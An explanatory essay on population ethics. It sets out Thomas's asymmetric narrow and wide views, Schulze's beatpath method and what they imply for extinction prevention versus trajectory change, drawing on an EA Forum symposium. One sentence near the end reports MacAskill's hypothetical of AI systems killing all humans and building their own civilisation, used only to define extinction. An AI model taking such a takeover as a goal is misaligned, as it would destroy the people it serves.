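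Suppose the future people would have good lives even under business as usual. On the narrow, hard view, the only reason that counts is the cost to the present generation, so we ought to reject the policy. The narrow, soft view permits either choice. Pummer thinks we clearly must adopt the policy because it would make future people's lives better.

Wide views give that verdict by pairing different people, called counterparts, across the options. Thomas adapts this method from Meacham. It treats people with counterparts like necessary people, so creating Eve instead of Eve′ in Case 8 is like giving one person 1 instead of 10. Thomas makes as many pairs as possible and proceeds as if each way of doing so were equally likely to be correct.

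Suppose that *x* creates three people with welfare levels 9, 6 and 3, while *y* creates one different person at 8. Anyone in *x* might be the counterpart of the person in *y*, and on average that counterpart has welfare 6. The other two are "excess" people, with 12 units between them on average. "Excess" refers to the extra number of people in the larger population, with an average share of its contingent welfare, rather than to particular individuals.

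Let *c* be the difference in the welfare of the non-excess contingent people, which here is 6 − 8 = −2. Let *e* be the welfare of the excess people, which here is 12. If *x* is the option with at least as many people, the strength of the reasons for choosing it is:

| | If *e* is negative | If *e* is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, soft view | *n* + *c* + *e* | (*n* + *c*) offset by *e* |
| Wide, hard view | *n* + *c* + *e* | *n* + *c* |

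In the example, the hard view gives −2, so we ought to create the one person at 8. On the soft view, 12 offsets the −2 to give 0, so either option is permissible. Both views require Act 2 over Act 1 in Case 8, where there are no excess people and *c* is 10 − 1 = 9. Both use average shares, so they also permit a mixture of good and bad lives whose average is good, without a separate rule for offsetting bad lives.

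Under risk, all four formulas stay the same, but every quantity in them becomes an expectation. In a given state, a person counts as necessary if they exist under both acts and as contingent if they exist under only one. For the wide views, the number of excess people is the difference between the expected numbers of contingent people under the two acts. Their average welfare is the expected total welfare of contingent people divided by the expected number of contingent people.

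### Objections to wide views

Wide views have an awkward implication in Case 7, where Act 1 creates Eve at welfare level 1 if a fair coin lands heads and Act 2 creates her at level 10 if it lands tails. Each act creates half a person in expectation, so there are no excess people, and *c* is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 in favour of Act 2, which we therefore ought to choose. But if we knew that the coin had landed heads, Act 1 would create one person with a good life and Act 2 would create no one, so under the Asymmetry we may choose either. The same is true if we knew that it had landed tails. It is hard to see how not knowing the result could create a duty that we would not have whichever result we learned.

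Thomas uses Case 9 to show that if we accept the supervenience principles, we can't accept the wide verdict in Case 8 and reject it in Case 7.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | Ann at 1 | Bea at 1 |
| Act 2 | Bea at 10 | Ann at 10 |

However the coin lands, we are choosing between one person at 1 and a different person at 10, as in Case 8. But Ann gets 1 under Act 1 only if the coin lands heads, and 10 under Act 2 only if it lands tails, so her position is the same as Eve's in Case 7. Bea's is too, with heads and tails swapped.

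The wide verdict in Case 7 also has some appeal, and Thomas agrees that choosing Act 1 would seem gratuitous. He suggests that Act 2 may be the better act even if we have no duty to choose it. On this picture, acts are better or worse according to their expected total welfare, but not every fact that makes an act better can make it obligatory. A narrow view can then accommodate part of the intuition in both Case 7 and Case 8.

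David Boonin's 2014 book on the non-identity problem contains an objection that doesn't involve risk. Suppose that Eve in Case 8 is a horse, whose welfare is fairly low even though its life is good for a horse, and that Eve′ is a human. Few people would object to creating the horse instead of the human. Yet if changes of identity make no difference, this should be as bad as giving an individual a life at 1 when that same individual could have had a life at 10. A defender of a wide view could answer that a horse and a human are not counterparts although two humans are, but would then have to explain who can be a counterpart of whom.

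Pummer looks for a solution that doesn't use counterparts. Suppose we can create Amy, with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, or Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's suffering gives us a requiring reason to create Bobby instead. Her happiness doesn't cancel this reason, because in Pummer's view a permitting reason to create one person instead of another depends on the *extra* happiness the first would have, and Amy would have no more happiness than Bobby. So we ought not to create Amy. But if neither life contained suffering and Amy would have 20 fewer years of happiness, nothing in Pummer's account of happiness would require us to create Bobby. The approach therefore covers non-identity cases in which the worse lives contain more suffering, but not a pure case like Case 8. Thomas does not claim to know the right answer to Case 8, though he calls the narrow,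 soft view the most theoretically natural of the four.

### Choices with more than two options

With three or more options, the pairwise verdicts can run in a circle. Case 2 is a version of Parfit's mere addition paradox.

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Act 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Act 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On the narrow, hard view, Act 2 beats Act 1 by 5, because Adam gains 5. Act 3 beats Act 2 by 30, because the same people exist in both and their total rises from 315 to 345. But Act 1 beats Act 3 by 5, because Adam would lose 5 and the new good lives can't offset his loss.

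Under Pummer's rule, an act is wrong if any alternative defeats it, meaning that the requiring reasons favour the alternative and no strong enough permitting reason supports the act. Combined with the hard verdicts in Case 2, this rule would make all three acts wrong. Thomas wants at least one act to be permissible, so he borrows Markus Schulze's beatpath method from elections, where one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Schulze's method takes account of the sizes of the majorities, which Thomas replaces with the strengths of the reasons.

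A path from one option to another is a series of steps in which we ought to choose each option over the one before. A path is as strong as its weakest step. Option A is beatpath-better than option B if the strongest path from B to A is stronger than any path from A to B. An option is permissible if no option is beatpath-better than it.

In Case 2, the path from Act 2 to Act 3 has a strength of 30. The only path back goes through Act 1 and has a strength of 5, so Act 3 is beatpath-better than Act 2. The strongest paths between Act 1 and each of the other acts have a strength of 5 in both directions. Acts 1 and 3 are therefore permissible, but Act 2 is not.

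Beatpath also guarantees that if we ought to choose an option over each alternative in a pairwise choice, we ought to choose it when all the options are available. The Harm Minimization View breaks this rule in an example from Jacob Ross. Adam alone exists at 10 under Act 1, Adam and Eve both have 20 under Act 2, and Adam has −200 and Eve 100 under Act 3. The view requires Act 2 when the only alternative is Act 1 or Act 3. When all three are available, it requires Act 1, because Eve falls 80 short of her best outcome under Act 2, while Adam falls only 10 short of his under Act 1.

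A simpler method, based on the Schwartz set, ignores the strengths of reasons and permits every option in a circle like that of Case 2. Thomas rejects it because it would permit pointless losses. Suppose we add Act 4 to Case 2, under which Adam exists alone at 99. Act 4 is worse than Act 1 for Adam and better for no one. But it beats Act 3 by 4, so it joins the circle, and the Schwartz method permits it. A long enough series of such additions would let us choose an option that left Adam a million units worse off without benefiting anyone. Beatpath rules out Act 4 because the strongest path from Act 4 to Act 1 has a strength of 5, while the strongest path back has a strength of only 4. Thomas's argument covers options that are all available at once, and he does not address sequences of choices.

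Beatpath also has surprising results. On the narrow, soft view, the new lives in Case 2 offset Adam's loss, so we may choose either Act 1 or Act 3 if those are the only options. This means there is no circle. But Act 2 still beats Act 1, and Act 3 still beats Act 2, so only Act 3 is permissible when all three are available. The sacrifice from Adam is therefore required on the soft view but optional on the hard view.

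Campbell and Kaczmarek proved that some theories of this kind must have at least one of a set of unwelcome results, and the same pattern produces one of them. In their example, Ella exists whatever we do.

| | Ella | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | does not exist |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

If only Options 1 and 3 are available, none of Thomas's four formulas requires us to make Ella's bad life worse in order to create Fred, and the hard formulas forbid it. But Option 2 beats Option 1 by 10, and Option 3 beats Option 2 by 988, so once Option 2 is available, beatpath requires Option 3 on all four theories, which gives Ella the worst life she could have had. On these theories, we have a duty to make Ella worse off only because we've added Option 2, which would have made her better off but which we are not allowed to choose. Totalism also requires Option 3, but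 it does so whether or not Option 2 is available.

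## What follows for extinction risk and the long-term future?

Thomas ends the working paper with a simplified choice about the future of humanity. All four of the paper's theories rule out doing nothing in this case, because we could turn a poor future into a good one. None of them requires us to make sacrifices to prevent extinction.

### The three options

The case involves three possible futures. In the great future, a huge number of people, say 10²⁰, all have lives well worth living. In the drab future there are just as many people, but their lives are on average barely worth living. In the extinct future there is nobody. Thomas compares three options:

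- (A) Keep the status quo. This will probably lead to the great future, but there are small and equal chances of the drab future and the extinct future.
- (B) Remove the risk of extinction, so that the great future replaces the extinct one, at some cost to present people.
- (C) Change humanity's trajectory, so that the great future replaces the drab one, at the same cost to present people.

He also makes these assumptions:

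- B and C have the same expected total welfare, and A has less, so a Totalist would permit B and C and forbid A.
- The people in the drab future would be completely different from the people in the great future that C puts in its place. Otherwise, our choice has no effect on who the future people are.
- The drab future contains both good and bad lives. The expected amount of negative welfare in the bad ones is greater than the cost to present people.

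The last assumption is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a drab future could contain far more bad lives than there are people alive today, even if bad lives were very rare. If one life in a billion were bad, a population of 10²⁰ would include 100 billion bad lives. A 1% chance of that future would mean a billion bad lives in expectation.

### The verdicts in numbers

Thomas gives no figures for this case, so these are illustrative. Suppose the drab and extinct futures each have a 1% chance, and B or C would lower present people's welfare by 1 unit. The great future has total welfare of 10,000. The drab future has good lives totalling 1,000 and bad lives totalling −1,000, which rounds "barely worth living" down to an average of zero.

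| | 98% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | Cost to present people | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | great | drab | extinct | 0 | 9,800 |
| B | great | drab | great | 1 | 9,899 |
| C | great | great | extinct | 1 | 9,899 |

Compared with A, C prevents bad lives worth 1% of 1,000, or 10, but involves a loss of 1. On the narrow views, this gives a reason of 9 to choose C. The extra good lives don't add to this reason, because they belong to different people and can only offset reasons on the other side. On the wide views, the people of the drab and great futures are counterparts, so the whole improvement counts. It is worth 1% of 10,000, or 100, which leaves a reason of 99 after subtracting the loss.

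Compared with A, B adds good lives worth 100 in expectation but involves a loss of 1. On the soft views, the good lives cancel the loss, so we may choose either option. On the hard views, they can't cancel it, so we have a reason of strength 1 to choose A.

The choice between B and C is closer. On the narrow views, B's 10 extra units of good lives cancel C's advantage of 10 in preventing bad lives. On the wide views, there is a reason of strength 50 to choose C, because B creates twice as many contingent people with the same total welfare, so their average welfare is half as high. B's extra good lives cancel this reason on the soft view but not on the hard one.

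| | C over A | A over B | C over B | Permissible options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | 9 | 0 | 0 | B and C |
| Narrow, hard | 9 | 1 | 0 | C |
| Wide, soft | 99 | 0 | 0 | B and C |
| Wide, hard | 99 | 1 | 50 | C |

On the narrow, hard view, either B or C is permissible if they are the only options. B becomes impermissible when A is also available, because A beats B and C beats A, and under beatpath this forms a path from B to C with no path back.

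Thomas expected the theories to tend to count against B, given the Asymmetry. He was more surprised that all four rule out A, especially the narrow, soft view, which seems the most permissive.

### Changing the assumptions

The narrow views reject A only if the drab future is bad enough. With these probabilities and costs, its bad lives must total worse than −100. Suppose instead that its bad lives total −50 and its good lives 50. C then prevents 0.5 units of negative welfare in expectation, at a cost of 1. The narrow, soft view permits all three options, because the extra good lives under C cancel the remaining reason of 0.5 for A. The narrow, hard view requires A. The wide views still favour C over A by 99, since the average life in the drab future is no better than before.

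It also matters that the great future contains no bad lives. Suppose it instead had good lives totalling 11,000 and bad lives totalling −1,000, which would keep the overall total at 10,000. C would then prevent no bad lives on balance, although it would make the average life much better. By Thomas's formulas, the narrow, soft view would again permit every option, and the narrow, hard view would require A. Narrow views therefore support changing the trajectory only as a way to reduce the negative welfare in bad lives, at least when the change also determines who will exist. If the same people would exist in both futures, all four theories would count their gains in full.

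The narrow, hard verdict also depends on the order of calculation. Thomas tentatively rejects the method of first letting good lives offset bad ones within each option. If we used that method, the drab future's good lives would cancel its bad ones, leaving only the loss to present people, so the view would require A.

### Benefits to people alive now

The case against B depends on its cost to present people. But extinction could kill everyone alive, so preventing it might benefit them on balance. The EA Forum's *ethics of existential risk* points out that concern for present beings alone could justify reducing the risk. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism.)

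Thomas does not work through this possibility, but his formulas imply that all four theories would then favour B over A. If B gave present people a net benefit of 1, for example, there would be a reason of 1 to choose it over A on every view, because good lives never count against the option that creates them. If C still left present people worse off by 1, the narrow, hard view would also favour B over C by 2, so it would require B out of all three. Thomas remarks that it would be difficult to adjust the case so that any of the theories required B, but this therefore holds only if B leaves present people worse off overall.

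The benefit could be large. Cutting the risk of an event that would kill eight billion people by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued from the US government's value for a statistical life, about $10 million. At that rate, he said, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Tremlett and another participant doubted that a figure meant for much smaller trade-offs could be used this way. Even so, Thomas's assumption of a net cost fits small reductions in risk, or risks that would arise after present people have died, better than it fits a large and imminent threat.

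### Extinction prevention or trajectory change?

The symposium opened the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), which asked whether further work should go into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which we survive. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who accepts a version of the Asymmetry, leaned towards improving those futures. Preventing extinction would save billions of present people, but our descendants could be far more numerous, and he thought it mattered more that their lives go well if they exist.

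MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will exist, so we can't benefit those descendants. St Jules replied that wide views can still favour creating better-off people, and asymmetric views can still favour preventing bad lives. He cited Thomas's working paper for both points. The reply fits the three-option case, where C replaces the people of the drab future with different people.

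But Thomas also assumes that our choice has no other effect on who exists, which MacAskill denies. Suppose instead that B and C would change the identity of every future person. The narrow verdicts stay the same, because the great futures that occur under both options have equal totals and cancel out. On the wide, hard view, the reason for A over B falls from 1 to 0 with the numbers above, because adding another chance of the great future slightly raises the average welfare of the contingent people, just enough to offset the loss. C is still the only permissible option on that view.

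Existential risk usually includes both extinction and futures that are permanently much worse than they could have been. On Thomas's theories, these two kinds of risk call for different arguments. Preventing a future full of bad lives can be a duty even if it makes present people worse off. Preventing extinction at a net loss to them is optional on the soft views, and wrong on the hard views if the only alternative is to do nothing. If a policy did both for a welfare loss of 1, the narrow views would favour it over A by 9 and the wide views by 99, the same margins by which they favour C over A. One participant in the symposium suggested that a more careful transition to highly capable AI would be such a policy, since it could lower the risk of extinction and also improve the futures in which we survive.

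AI also makes it harder to say what counts as extinction. In the debate, the term meant the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. MacAskill pointed out that if AI systems killed all humans and built their own civilisation, this would not be extinction in that sense, so most work on AI safety would count as improving the future. Thomas considers only the welfare of humans, or "people". To apply his theories to such a takeover, we would need to know whether the AI systems had welfare and how good their lives were. MacAskill was at least 80% confident that many of them would be conscious, but Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, thought they probably would not be.

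Thomas also stipulates that B and C cost the same and produce the same expected total welfare. In the symposium, Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, doubted that real efforts to improve the future would be so reliable. Extinction is permanent, but changes in values and institutions may wear off unless some event locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in was quite a bit more likely than extinction this century, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

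### Does the Asymmetry favour extinction?

Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the Asymmetry favours extinction even when nobody alive would be worse off for continuing the species. He imagined a last generation that would be equally happy with or without children. Among their billions of possible descendants, a few would surely be miserable. Under the Asymmetry, that misery would be a reason against creating these descendants, but the happiness of all the others would not be a reason in favour.

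The Harm Minimization View has the same problem with mixed populations, but here the claim is about which outcome is *better*. On this version of the Asymmetry, adding a bad life makes an outcome worse, and adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug's conclusion follows only if a bad thing combined with a neutral thing must always be bad overall, and that people who accept the Asymmetry have good reason to deny this.

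| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Outcome 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Outcome 3 is plausibly better than Outcome 2, because the same people exist in both and Csaba gains 4 while Beom-seok loses only 2. So if Outcome 1 were better than Outcome 3, it would also be better than Outcome 2. But Outcome 2 only adds two good lives to Outcome 1, and adding good lives is supposed to be neutral. Outcome 1 is therefore not better than Outcome 3, even though Outcome 3 contains a bad life. Adding a good life, though supposedly neutral, has offset the bad one. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

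The same property is a problem for people who want humanity to survive. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that if adding good lives is neutral, it can cancel good things too. Suppose that Afryea could exist alone with welfare 5, or with welfare 6 alongside Beom-seok with welfare 1, or that both could exist with welfare 5. The third outcome is not better than the first, because it only adds a good life. But it is better than the second, because the same two people are equally well off and have more welfare in total. So the second can't be better than the first, although Afryea gains from it and Beom-seok's life is good. Similarly, future good lives might cancel the other reasons for wanting humanity to survive, and then extinction would be no worse than survival.

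Thomas's theories agree with the reply to Holtug but avoid this further result. On his definition of offsetting, a good life can weaken only the reasons against creating it. The reason to provide Afryea's gain therefore keeps its full strength, and all four theories require choosing the second option over the first when only those two are available. Mogensen's argument rules out this pattern for "better than", which is transitive, but "ought to choose over" is not transitive on Thomas's account.

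If future lives would be bad on average, all four theories imply that creating them is wrong, so none of this supports preventing extinction. Mogensen also notes that some people would welcome human extinction because of how humans treat other animals, whose welfare Thomas leaves out.

### What is required and what is best

In the symposium, Mogensen suggested that Thomas and Pummer were probably proposing theories of obligation. He found such theories much more plausible than the claim that creating happy people doesn't make an outcome better. He gave an argument against that claim, and thought he owed the argument to Thomas.

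| | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | −2 | does not exist | does not exist |
| X | 5 | does not exist | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 2 | does not exist |
| Z | 5 | −2 | 6 | does not exist |

X seems clearly better than W, since it avoids a bad life and adds two good ones. X and Y are equally good, because they have the same number of people at each level. Y and Z both have a total of 9. Mogensen said that Z was better than Y because its total was higher, but the argument works just as well if they are equally good. If X is better than W, then Z must be better than W. But Z differs from W only by one extra good life. So if adding good lives is neutral, X can't be better than W, a conclusion Mogensen considered absurd.

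St Jules, who doubts that outcomes have an objective ranking, found the example a compelling argument against one. Thomas's view does not have this difficulty as a theory of obligation. All four of his theories require choosing X over W and permit either choice between Z and W.

Thomas presents his theories as theories of what we ought to choose, although St Jules thought the working paper took no position on whether they were about value or obligation. Thomas also accepts that "better than" is transitive. If expected total welfare measures how good an act is, as he suggests it may, B and C are each 99 units better than A in the numerical example.

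Someone who held a soft view could therefore say that preventing extinction would do an enormous amount of good and still deny that we must make sacrifices to prevent it. The soft theories always permit the option with the highest expected total welfare. The hard theories are harder to reconcile with this account of value, because they forbid B in a straight choice with A, even though B is much better.

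In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) draws a similar line between permission and requirement but takes a different view of value. Roberts is responding to Jeff McMahan, who considers human extinction the worst practically possible outcome. Roberts agrees with McMahan that people who never exist matter morally, and that a good life benefits the person who has it. But it doesn't follow that the loss of that benefit counts against a world in which the person never exists. Roberts suggests that a loss counts only against worlds where the person who suffers it exists at some time. McMahan would need to refute this to explain why extinction is so bad.

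McMahan's main counterexample is a choice about whether to populate a distant planet, where many people would have good lives and fewer would have bad ones. He argues that populating it would be wrong if the good lives count for nothing. Roberts replies that we may populate it because each possible person has a much better chance of a good life than of a bad one, and denies that some people's happiness makes up for the misery of others. Thomas thinks that explaining this by each person's chances and explaining it by compensation between people are closely related, because his three supervenience principles make a gamble for each person equivalent to a mixture of lives in a group.

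Roberts and Thomas disagree more about which outcome is better. Roberts thinks that although we are permitted to create the populated planet, its miserable minority would make it worse than an empty one. If total welfare measures value, as Thomas suggests it might, the populated planet would be better.

In a passage Roberts quotes, McMahan acknowledges a dilemma. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, then so are the reasons to prevent extinction and to create a better-off person instead of a worse-off one. If it is strong, people will have a duty to have children much more often than most of us would accept. Thomas's wide theories separate two of these reasons, since they can strongly require us to create the better-off person while never requiring us to create anyone just because their life would be good. But they don't imply a duty to prevent extinction for the sake of the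 people who would otherwise never exist.
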